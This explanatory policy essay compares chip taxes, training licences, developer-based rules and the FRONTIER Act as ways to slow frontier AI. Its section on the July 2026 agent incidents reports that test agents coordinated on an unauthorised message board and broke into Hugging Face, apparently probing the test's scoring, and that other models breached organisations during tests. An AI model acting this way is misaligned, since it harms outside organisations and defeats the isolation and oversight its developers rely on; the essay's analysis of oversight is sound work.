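A power to block releases is weaker than a licensing requirement, even though either can keep a model off the market. If an overworked agency does nothing for six months, a developer under a licensing law has to wait, while a developer under the Senate draft, as reported, could release its model. To block it, the agency would have to find the danger and act in time. It would probably then have to defend its decision in court with evidence that the model was unsafe, whereas a licensing law can require the company to show that its model is safe.

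The draft concerns release, so it would do little about a model that is dangerous while still inside the company. It would slow frontier AI only indirectly, by making developers less confident that they could sell the models they train.

### Thresholds in proposed treaties

Proposals for international agreements set compute limits that differ by factors of thousands. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose the lowest limit, in a treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, proposes one of the highest in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The last column shows the cost of the chips, calculated as in the tax example, where a run of 10²⁷ FLOP used up $600 million worth of chips.

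| Proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | What would apply | Cost of chips used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligence treaty | 10²² | Declaration and monitoring | $6,000 |
| Superintelligence treaty | 10²³, post-training only | Prohibition | $60,000 |
| Superintelligence treaty | 10²⁴ | Prohibition | $600,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | Prohibition until countries agree to lift it | $600 million |

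Aguirre's cap would allow existing models of moderate size but prevent much larger ones. He would also limit the speed at which anyone runs a model to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The treaty would prohibit new training runs even one thirty-sixth the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. It sets the limit well below the current frontier because better algorithms could one day produce a dangerous model with much less compute.

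A low limit is safer in that respect but much harder to enforce. A single server with eight H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about five weeks. Inspectors would have to track machines that fit in a cupboard, and it would no longer be true that only a few giant runs need watching.

### Compute as a measure of risk

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, objects to all of these thresholds. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is very uncertain and changes quickly. Nobody has shown that danger begins at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers can also improve a finished model without adding to its training compute, by giving it tools or more time to reason.

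One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the usual approximation, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and the Llama model about 7 × 10²³, less than a fifth as much. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one. This is good evidence that any fixed threshold goes out of date, but weaker evidence against using compute to compare models at a given time, because these two were trained in different years with different methods. Among models that one developer trains in the same year, the larger ones are usually more capable. Hooker recommends thresholds that move with the field and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

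Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler addressed much of this in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which first appeared two months before Hooker's essay. They agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and say it shouldn't alone determine which precautions a developer must take. In their view, a threshold should pick out models for closer scrutiny, and tests should then show which precautions each model needs. They prefer compute to other measures for this first step because developers can calculate it before training and outsiders can check it.

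Breast-cancer screening works in a similar way. Doctors invite women above a certain age, although age is a poor guide to which of them have cancer, and nobody is treated because of age alone. If the threshold triggers only notice or testing, Heim and Koessler's answer to Hooker is convincing, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some paperwork and run some tests. Dangerous models below the threshold remain a problem, but other rules can cover some of them, as Biden's order did with its lower threshold for biological models.

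A licence makes false alarms more expensive. A nine-month run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs $3.2 billion of chips. If the chips last four years and stand idle for three months while officials consider the application, the delay costs $200 million, which is more than the 25% tax would have added to the cost of the run. The developer could use the chips for other work in the meantime, so the real cost would be lower, but still much more than the cost of filling in a form.

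Heim and Koessler's answer still works for a licence to deploy, because the threshold only determines which models are examined, and the decision rests on the results. It works less well for a licence to train, because there is no model to examine yet. Officials would have to rely on the developer's record, its plans and the size of the run. They would be predicting abilities from scale, which Hooker says people do badly. Granting permission in stages would help. For example, a developer could train with up to a quarter of the planned compute, have that version tested and then apply to continue. Even then, later training could add abilities that the early tests missed.

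The answer doesn't work for an outright ban above a fixed number of FLOP, because compute alone determines whether a run is allowed. Nor does it work for the opening pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, which would stop every covered run, however harmless.

People who want training banned or licensed can reply that needless delays are worth the price. If each delay to a harmless run cost $200 million, delaying 100 of them would cost $20 billion. If the delays reduced the chance of a disaster that killed ten million people by one in a thousand, the expected saving would be $130 billion, far more than the delays cost. But nobody has evidence for the one in a thousand, and at one in ten thousand the delays would cost more than they saved.

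## The case against both, and for regulating firms or uses

Some opponents of chip taxes and training licences think governments shouldn't slow AI at all. Others want close oversight of frontier AI but don't think the rules should be based on chips or training runs.

### Why economists avoid taxing inputs

Yale economist Pascual Restrepo points out that companies already use AI to discover drugs, forecast the weather and detect fraud, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). A tax on computing would make these uses more expensive. The Reason Foundation contrasts computing with cigarettes, which governments tax to reduce smoking.

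This complaint is based on a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They showed that a government able to tax what consumers buy should generally not tax intermediate goods, which companies buy to make other things. Albrecht applies their result to computing.

Suppose a drug company can screen a set of molecules with $1 million of computing or $1.2 million of laboratory work. It chooses computing. A 25% tax on computing raises that price to $1.25 million, so the company switches to the laboratory. The screening now costs $200,000 more than it did before the tax, and the government collects nothing. If the government had taxed the finished drug instead, the company would have owed the same tax whichever method it used, so it would have kept using computing.

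Accelerators last for years, so they are also capital. Albrecht cites 1980s work by Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd implying that the best long-run tax on capital is zero. Investors who can put their money elsewhere won't accept a lower return for long, so they build fewer data centers. With less equipment to work with, workers earn lower wages and so end up paying much of the tax. This result is less secure than Diamond and Mirrlees's, because Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning showed in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation* (2020) that even in Judd's own model the best long-run tax can be well above zero.

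Albrecht adds that the tax would compound down the supply chain, much as he says a 10% tariff on car parts can become a 30% tax on the finished car. This seems overstated for a chip excise, which the government would collect only once. If chips make up 10% of a company's costs, a 25% tax on them raises its costs by 2.5%, plus whatever its suppliers add to their margins.

Diamond and Mirrlees also assume that an input's price covers any harm its use does to other people. When it doesn't, the standard remedy is a Pigouvian tax. If the drug company's computing did outsiders $300,000 of expected harm, its full cost would be $1.3 million, and a tax that led the company to use the laboratory instead would save society $100,000. Whether the tax is worthwhile therefore depends on the size of the harm.

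Albrecht accepts this exception but distrusts it, because people can claim external harms or benefits for almost anything they like or dislike. He finds two benefits plausible, that chipmakers learn as they produce more, which makes later chips cheaper, and that other industries base inventions on cheap computing. He concedes that Nvidia may keep most of the gain from its own learning, in which case it wouldn't count as a benefit to outsiders.

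ITIF puts more weight on productivity. Official projections have output per hour growing by 1.4% a year until 2035, while in the 1960s it often grew by more than 3%. Over ten years, workers would produce about 15% more per hour at the first rate and 34% more at 3%. That would be a lot to give up, but ITIF doesn't estimate how much of the extra growth a tax would prevent. Neither ITIF nor the Reason Foundation weighs the lost productivity against the chance of a catastrophe, so their case against a tax meant to prevent disasters is incomplete, as is Korinek and Lockwood's.

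Their warning that investment would move abroad matters whatever the tax is for. ITIF says that AI companies are already looking at sites in Brazil and Mexico, and Albrecht expects training runs to go to Canada or the Gulf states. A company would save more by installing a chip in an untaxed country than by getting free electricity in the United States. A 25% tax on an H100 is $7,500, while the electricity to run it continuously for four years costs about $3,500. That assumes the chip and its share of the server draw about 1.25 kilowatts, or about 44,000 kilowatt-hours over the four years, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

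Export licences could rule out some countries. But if companies moved abroad, the tax would mainly change where they build AI, and American inspectors would lose easy access to their data centers. A training licence has the same weakness if developers can train abroad.

### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose placing legal duties on the companies that build frontier AI. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They count five to ten American companies at the frontier and expect that list to change much more slowly than the models.

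Like Hooker, they doubt that training compute will remain a good indicator of how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved on earlier models by reasoning for longer before it answered. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

Other dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a powerful new algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Dozens of small models, each below the threshold, might together complete a task that none could alone.

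Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. Regulators supervise the bank itself because mismanagement can make a savings account unsafe overnight. Drug regulators can instead approve each product, because a pill's maker doesn't usually do anything that makes it more dangerous after it leaves the factory. The bank comparison suits AI that runs in the developer's own data centers, where the developer keeps changing the model and its safeguards, but it suits models with published weights less well.

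A strict firm-based licence could slow AI as much as a licence that depends on compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan list options for regulating firms that range from publishing safety information to operating licences and constant inspection, as at nuclear power plants, but they don't choose between them.

People who prefer to regulate uses would control what companies do with AI, for example in hiring or lending, and leave developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that such rules can be the most burdensome, because far more companies use AI than build it. They cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that covered AI systems with a material effect on access to jobs and services. Under the bill, a company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write a risk plan and an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm helps decide who sees the ad.

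They also think rules on use come too late for some dangers. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can do little to detect that, and they may be the ones it deceives.

### The FRONTIER Act and Illinois's SB 315

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House in July 2026. The bill combines a compute threshold with tests of company size. It covers developers that train, or start to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer's obligations then depend on its revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. The bill counts affiliated companies together, so a developer couldn't avoid these obligations by dividing its spending among subsidiaries.

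| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model it releases; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register; publish and follow a safety plan; undergo a yearly audit; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
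| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the act's yearly audit checks only whether a large developer has followed its safety plan. A very large developer also needs a verifier to judge whether its plan and safeguards are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Setting a Pigouvian tax requires a similar estimate of expected harm, and verifiers have no better way to quantify that harm than the officials setting the tax.

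Under the bill, a large developer must have a current registration statement on file to develop or operate a frontier model. This looks a little like a licence, but the statement mainly covers ownership and contact details, and officials have no power to refuse registration because a model is dangerous.

The bill's strongest provision lets the Secretary of Commerce order any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model. The secretary must first find an imminent risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a violent or property crime unsupervised, or escaping control.

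A provisional order could last up to 45 days. If the developer asked for a hearing, the government would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Anyone who violated an order could owe $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the same grounds. LawAI, which researches AI law, had criticised the use of older powers that were never designed for frontier AI and give the affected company no due process. The House bill would replace them with a defined procedure. It could stop a particular model that officials had found dangerous, but it couldn't slow the whole industry the way a licensing system could.

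Illinois's SB 315 also uses a revenue test and outside audits, but it creates no comparable power to suspend development. The FRONTIER Act's July text would override SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. States could no longer set their own requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports.

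### The November rewrite

Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that more than 200 state legislators asked Congress in June to leave state laws alone. On 19 November, after the Democrats' election victories, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would set a minimum standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States could keep more protective laws, so Illinois could still enforce any stricter audit rules.

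Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law is more protective. Deciding could be difficult if, for example, a state required more frequent audits of fewer companies.

The rewrite would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. She hadn't released the full text by the end of November.

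### A start-up with money but no revenue

The bill aims in part to spare start-ups. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, praised it for covering only the handful of companies at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. But a start-up can aim for the frontier before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product on the market.

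Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover such a company once it spent more than $1 billion in a year. Under the House bill, it would need $50 million in revenue to count as large, however much it spent. Suppose it trained a model with 10²⁷ operations and used it only internally. It would have to report serious incidents, but it wouldn't have to register, publish a safety plan or hire an auditor. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model but might not know it existed. Congress could largely fix this by dropping the revenue test and counting only spending. Requiring notice before large training runs would also fix it.

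If dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models well behind the frontier, a threshold of either $1 billion in spending or 10²⁶ operations would miss some of the companies that matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. The bill's July text would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them.

### The agent incidents of July 2026

In the OpenAI incident that Sanders's office cited in support of his bill, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the company Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR, a research group that tests frontier models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying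 mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

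Neither a rule on sales nor rules on how customers use AI would have stopped agents that OpenAI was still testing. A duty to test models before release wouldn't have been enough either, because the testing caused the harm. Legislators could define "use" to include a developer's own tests, but they would then be regulating developers. The incidents strongly support Ball and Ramakrishnan's claim that rules on use can come too late.

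The House bill might not have prevented the attack either. OpenAI would almost certainly have counted as a very large developer, and the attack would probably have counted as a "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define. But the 72-hour reporting deadline starts only when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. If OpenAI reached that point on 20 July, its report would have been due on 23 July, ten days after the attack ended and a week after Hugging Face made it public. Even then, the secretary might not have been able to suspend the agents, because a break-in at one company doesn't necessarily show an imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

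Outside verifiers would have had the best chance of preventing the attack, since the bill requires them to assess risks from internal use. They would have had to check before the test began that the agents were really isolated. Officials running a training licence would have had to do the same, by making secure testing a condition of the licence and inspecting for it.

Employees might notice a badly isolated test before any inspector does. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill let members of the public report serious incidents confidentially, but it did not protect employees who reported them from retaliation.

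## Which developers and activities each instrument reaches

Any rule meant to slow frontier AI can burden people whose work poses no frontier risk, such as a hospital that buys a server to read X-rays. It can also miss people whose work does, as the FRONTIER Act's heavier duties would miss a start-up with billions of dollars but no revenue. Widening a rule usually catches more dangerous developers but also burdens more harmless ones.

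### How many buyers, models and companies

A chip tax has the widest reach of the three instruments. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. By then, chipmakers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five companies' share leaves about 5.8 million H100-equivalents for everyone else. Nobody has fully counted these other owners, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists a significant minority of chips under "Other". If a tenth of the 5.8 million sat in clusters of 100, there would be 5,800 such clusters. A worldwide chip tax would therefore probably reach thousands of owners, and far more people who rent chips.

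Training compute thresholds reach far fewer developers. The 33 models that Epoch AI had placed above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025 came from 12 developers. Some of these models look like poor targets for a rule about catastrophic risk, including three that generate video and one that belongs to Aramco, the Saudi oil company. Only two had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have excluded Aramco's model, but by the same estimates it would also have missed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

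Those estimates are rough. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI often inferred training compute from test scores. It checked this method against known cases and found it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. GPT-4.5's training compute, estimated at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, may have exceeded 10²⁶. Another 22 models might have exceeded 10²⁵.

The number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP has probably grown a lot since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such notable models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. The projection counts a model and its post-trained versions as one, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more. Lower thresholds cover many more models. At least 324 were probably above 10²³ FLOP at the time of the projection.

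California combines its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with a revenue threshold of $500 million. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all pass the revenue test if their parent companies' revenue counts. All five also have more than enough chips to reach the compute threshold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives SpaceXAI the fewest, about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Using all of them, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about five days. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia could also be covered, depending on what they train, for a total of about five to eight American companies. This is close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's count of five to ten. The revenue test does little to distinguish between these companies and mainly exempts start-ups.

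### Five cases

The costs below are based on a 25% tax, H100s at $30,000 each and a four-year working life. The reporting duty and the licence both apply from 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute.

| Case | Chip tax | Reporting duty | Licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier laboratory with a very large data center | About $4.4 billion | Yes; perhaps $20 million a year | Yes; up to $200 million for a three-month wait |
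| University with 1,000 H100s | $7.5 million | No | No |
| Hospital with eight H100s | $60,000 | No | No |
| Cloud provider with 100,000 H100s | $750 million, partly passed on | Only if it trains such a model | Only if it trains such a model |
| Small laboratory that improves an open model | About $150,000, through its rent | No | No |

The frontier laboratory's data center resembles the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle site has computing capacity equivalent to about 700,000 H100s and capital costs of about $35 billion. If chips made up half of those costs, a 25% tax would come to about $4.4 billion. The reporting cost is based on an assumed 40 staff at $500,000 each, and the cost of waiting for a licence is the earlier estimate for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

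Even if the university devoted all 1,000 chips to a single model for a year, it would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an eighth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The tax would still affect it, because a fixed budget of $30 million would buy only 800 chips instead of 1,000. The hospital only runs finished models, so no rule on training would apply to it, however many patients it served.

The cloud provider would pay the tax first and then try to recover it from customers. A chip that runs continuously for four years provides about 35,000 hours of computing, so a $7,500 tax adds about 21 cents to the cost of each hour, whoever rents the chip.

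A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model. Suppose the small laboratory downloads the raw pre-trained version of Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and adds 10²⁴ FLOP of its own post-training. The total is far below the 10²⁶ threshold. But according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. The result might therefore perform like a model trained with 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP or more. The chip tax would apply to this work, but $150,000 is unlikely to stop it.

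If training the open model had taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a law that added the original training to later work would cover everyone who fine-tuned the model, including a student who spent $50 on it. It would cover none of them if it counted only each developer's own computation.

### Heavy reinforcement learning

Training compute was a better guide to a model's ability when nearly all of it went into pre-training. Heim and Koessler recommended counting pre-training compute alone, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% and the scaling laws that link compute to performance describe pre-training. They also thought it impractical to measure compute again each time someone fine-tuned a model.

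Reinforcement learning is no longer always a small part of training compute. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it made Grok 4 in 2025 (Ord, 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). Epoch AI estimates that the full training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any run it knows of. If a developer trained a smaller model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for each stage, the total would be 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but a rule with a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that counted only pre-training would miss it.

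Counting both stages would close that gap but make the total harder to interpret. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, notes that Grok 4 doesn't seem to have improved much from its reinforcement learning, perhaps because the method is extremely inefficient. A model learns from every word of a text during pre-training, but during reinforcement learning it may write thousands of words before the training program gives it a single score. Two models with the same total could therefore differ a lot in ability, depending on how their developers divided the compute.

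### Long inference

Training compute also excludes the computation a finished model uses for each answer, whether it reasons for longer, as o1 does, or attempts a problem many times and picks the best result. In an earlier version of the paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord warned that rapid growth in inference could derail the use of compute thresholds.

Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times more inference than usual. If an ordinary answer cost one cent, each of these would cost $100. No company could serve a billion chatbot users at that price, but someone who wanted help with one weapon could easily pay it. Both would be using the same model weights, so a rule that classified the model by its training would treat them alike.

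Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested Ord's argument against published results on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Models trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 25 times as much inference to match the same results. The 25 is a rough figure, since the ratio was only 14 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on it, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed about 111,000.

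These rates are close to Ord's. To make up for a thousandfold difference in training, a developer would need about 3,000 times more inference at the lower rate and about 16,000 times more at the higher. The disagreement is over whether extra inference can make up for so large a difference. In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped improving beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at any given amount of inference.

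The small model's disadvantage also varied by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day. The larger one took nine times more compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one. On some easier tests, the smaller model gained at least as much. This suggests that on the hardest problems, which matter most for frontier risk, long inference is a weaker substitute for training. But the comparison involves only two models, and the number of tokens that newer models can use productively has generally grown.

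Ord doesn't conclude that governments should abandon thresholds either. The most capable models will probably still need a lot of training compute, and they benefit from long inference too. One of Ord's suggestions is to keep a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training and add a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models that developers have post-trained to reason at length. The lower threshold would cover the small laboratory, but also many harmless developers, since reasoning at length is now common in AI models.

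### A tax that treats all computation alike

A chip tax avoids the problem of deciding which computation to count. Pre-training, reinforcement learning, failed experiments and long inference all use chips, so a developer can't reduce its bill by moving computation from one stage to another. A small laboratory pays in proportion to the computing it uses, whichever model it starts from.

A chip tax reaches frontier developers, but it also reaches everyone else who uses AI chips. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five frontier developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. About 16 million were probably in operation worldwide, or 12 million if new chips took six months to install instead of three, so the five used between 38% and 51% of the total. If a tax had fallen equally on all that computing power, about half or more of the burden would have fallen on other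 users. Epoch AI thinks these include smaller AI developers, companies that run open models, and systems for biology, robotics and social media recommendations.

In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the other half to serve customers. If the other four frontier developers did the same, only about a fifth to a quarter of the world's AI computing power went into building frontier models.

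The tax may become better targeted without any change in the law, because frontier developers' share of the world's computing power is growing. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. In a rough illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total between them, keep growing a third faster than everyone else, and reach about 80% within five years. Epoch AI doesn't offer this as a forecast, and the two companies could run short of money or chips first.

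For now, the main problem with a flat chip tax is that it burdens harmless users. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP mostly fails by missing capable models trained with less compute, and adding a minimum revenue test exempts start-ups as well. A licence and a reporting duty with the same threshold miss the same models, but a licence puts a heavier burden on developers whose models are harmless. Lowering the threshold to catch more models would therefore do much more damage under a licence.

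### Exemptions and refunds

Exempting small purchases would be the simplest way to spare harmless users, but it wouldn't help those who rent from large cloud companies. If each buyer could get 1,000 chips a year tax-free, the university and the hospital would owe nothing on chips they bought themselves. But a hospital that rented from Amazon would still pay the extra 21 cents an hour, because Amazon buys far more than 1,000 chips. Five companies hold 71% of computing power, so most of it would remain taxable no matter who used it.

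The exemption would also help the small laboratory if it bought its own chips. A thousand H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, so the laboratory could do all its post-training without paying any tax.

The tax collector would need to know who will own the chips, which the first sale often doesn't show. Nvidia's direct customers are mostly companies such as Dell and HPE that build servers for others, according to *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The collector would also have to add up purchases by companies under the same owner. Otherwise a developer could buy 100,000 chips through 100 subsidiaries and avoid $750 million in tax.

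Refunds for approved uses could reach people who rent chips, and the US chip tariff of January 2026 already exempts some uses. Officials would first have to decide which uses to approve. Faivre and Cen describe a similar problem with taxing the electricity that AI uses. A search engine's results indirectly generate data for training AI models, so it isn't clear whether the electricity used to produce them should count as electricity used for AI.

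Officials would then have to check the claims. The same chip can be used to analyse X-rays by day and train a language model at night, so officials would need records for its whole working life. For a cloud provider with 100,000 chips, those records would cover about 3.5 billion chip-hours. Some would be hard to interpret because reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers, and an inspector might not know whether a chip's output was going to a customer or to a training program. A refund for companies with a safety licence would avoid the need to classify chip use, but the government would first need a licensing system.

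Another option is to tax only the computing used by a short list of frontier developers. Cloud companies already record each customer's hours for billing, so they could add the tax to OpenAI's and Anthropic's bills without knowing what either was running. The university and the hospital would pay nothing. The small laboratory would also pay nothing, so this tax would miss much the same developers as a rule based on company size.

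A tax on chips used for frontier AI would be harder to apply to Google and Meta, which mostly use their own chips and so receive no bill for using them. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta divided its chips about equally between frontier AI and systems that recommend posts and ads. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. At the H100's price, reclassifying a tenth of them as advertising work would save Meta about $1.7 billion in tax, and only someone with access to its internal records could tell whether the change was genuine.

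## Collecting a tax at fabs and ports compared with monitoring data centers

Officials could collect a flat tax on all accelerators without any of Meta's internal records, because the amount owed wouldn't depend on how a chip was used after its sale or import. Thresholds and licences depend on what developers do with their chips over the following years, so officials have to keep monitoring that use.

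### Who pays, and on which chips

The company that designed an accelerator would owe the tax at the first sale if the chip was made in the United States, and the importer would owe it at the port if the chip was made abroad. Most of the money would come from imports, because TSMC makes most accelerators in Taiwan. But TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona, and a tariff would not apply to any that never left the country.

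TSMC's records would help officials check tax returns, even though TSMC itself wouldn't pay the tax. Suppose it made 5 million accelerators for Nvidia in a year. If companies had paid tax on 3 million and documented the delivery of 1.9 million to other countries, officials could ask about the remaining 100,000. They would probably need Taiwan's cooperation to see TSMC's records.

The law also has to define an accelerator. A list of product names would go out of date with every new chip, so governments use performance instead. President Trump did this in January 2026, when he imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips. His proclamation, in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

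TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each input.

The calculation uses the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, so customs officers don't have to test the chip. Nvidia advertises about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second for its H200, which gives a TPP of about 15,800.

The tariff applies to a chip if its TPP is between 14,000 and 17,500 and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory, is between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. It also applies to chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second. The manufacturers' published specifications show that these ranges are narrow enough to pick out individual products.

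| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the tariff's bands? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The B200 is more than twice as fast as the H200 but escapes the tariff. A tax meant to slow AI would instead cover every chip above some minimum, which would give companies a reason to design chips just below that minimum. In 2022, Nvidia got under an American export limit by selling China a version of its A100 chip with slower connections.

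A charge per unit of performance would weaken that incentive. A tax of $7,500 on an H100 is about 47 cents per TPP point. At that rate, a chip with 10% less performance would owe only 10% less tax.

### Chips inside servers and chips that nobody sells

Many accelerators arrive already mounted in servers. The January proclamation already covers an article that contains a qualifying chip if it enters under one of three customs headings for computers and their parts, although *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) treats servers as something a later, wider tariff would reach. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's guidance for importers, *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*, gives no method for taxing the chip alone.

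A server with eight $30,000 chips and $60,000 of other parts would owe $75,000 under a 25% tax on the whole server, or $60,000 if the tax covered only the chips. Taxing the whole server gives companies a reason to import loose chips and assemble the servers in the United States. If only the chips were taxed, importers would have a reason to understate the chips' share of the price. Declaring the chips at $20,000 each and adding the difference to the other parts would save $20,000 in tax. Customs could catch this by asking for the invoice from the chips' original sale, but a fixed charge per chip would be simpler, because an officer would only need to know how many chips the server contained.

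A tax based on sale price is harder to apply to Google's TPUs, because when Google designs a chip, has it made and puts it in its own data center, no customer buys it. Federal excise law already treats a manufacturer's use of its own taxable product as a sale and bases the tax on the price of similar articles. That works for fishing rods, which many companies sell, but less well for a chip that has no close equivalent on the market.

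If Google instead owed tax on what it paid its suppliers, it would gain an advantage over companies that buy from Nvidia. Suppose a chip costs Google $8,000 and an Nvidia chip of equal performance sells for $30,000. A 25% tax would be $2,000 on the first and $7,500 on the second. This would encourage the largest developers to design their own chips, which smaller companies can't afford to do. A charge per TPP point would tax both chips equally.

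### Refunds for exports

Governments usually exempt exports from excise taxes. A US manufacturer can sell many taxable goods for export without paying the excise, provided it gets proof within six months that they left the country. Importers who re-export goods can often get the tariff refunded, which is called drawback.

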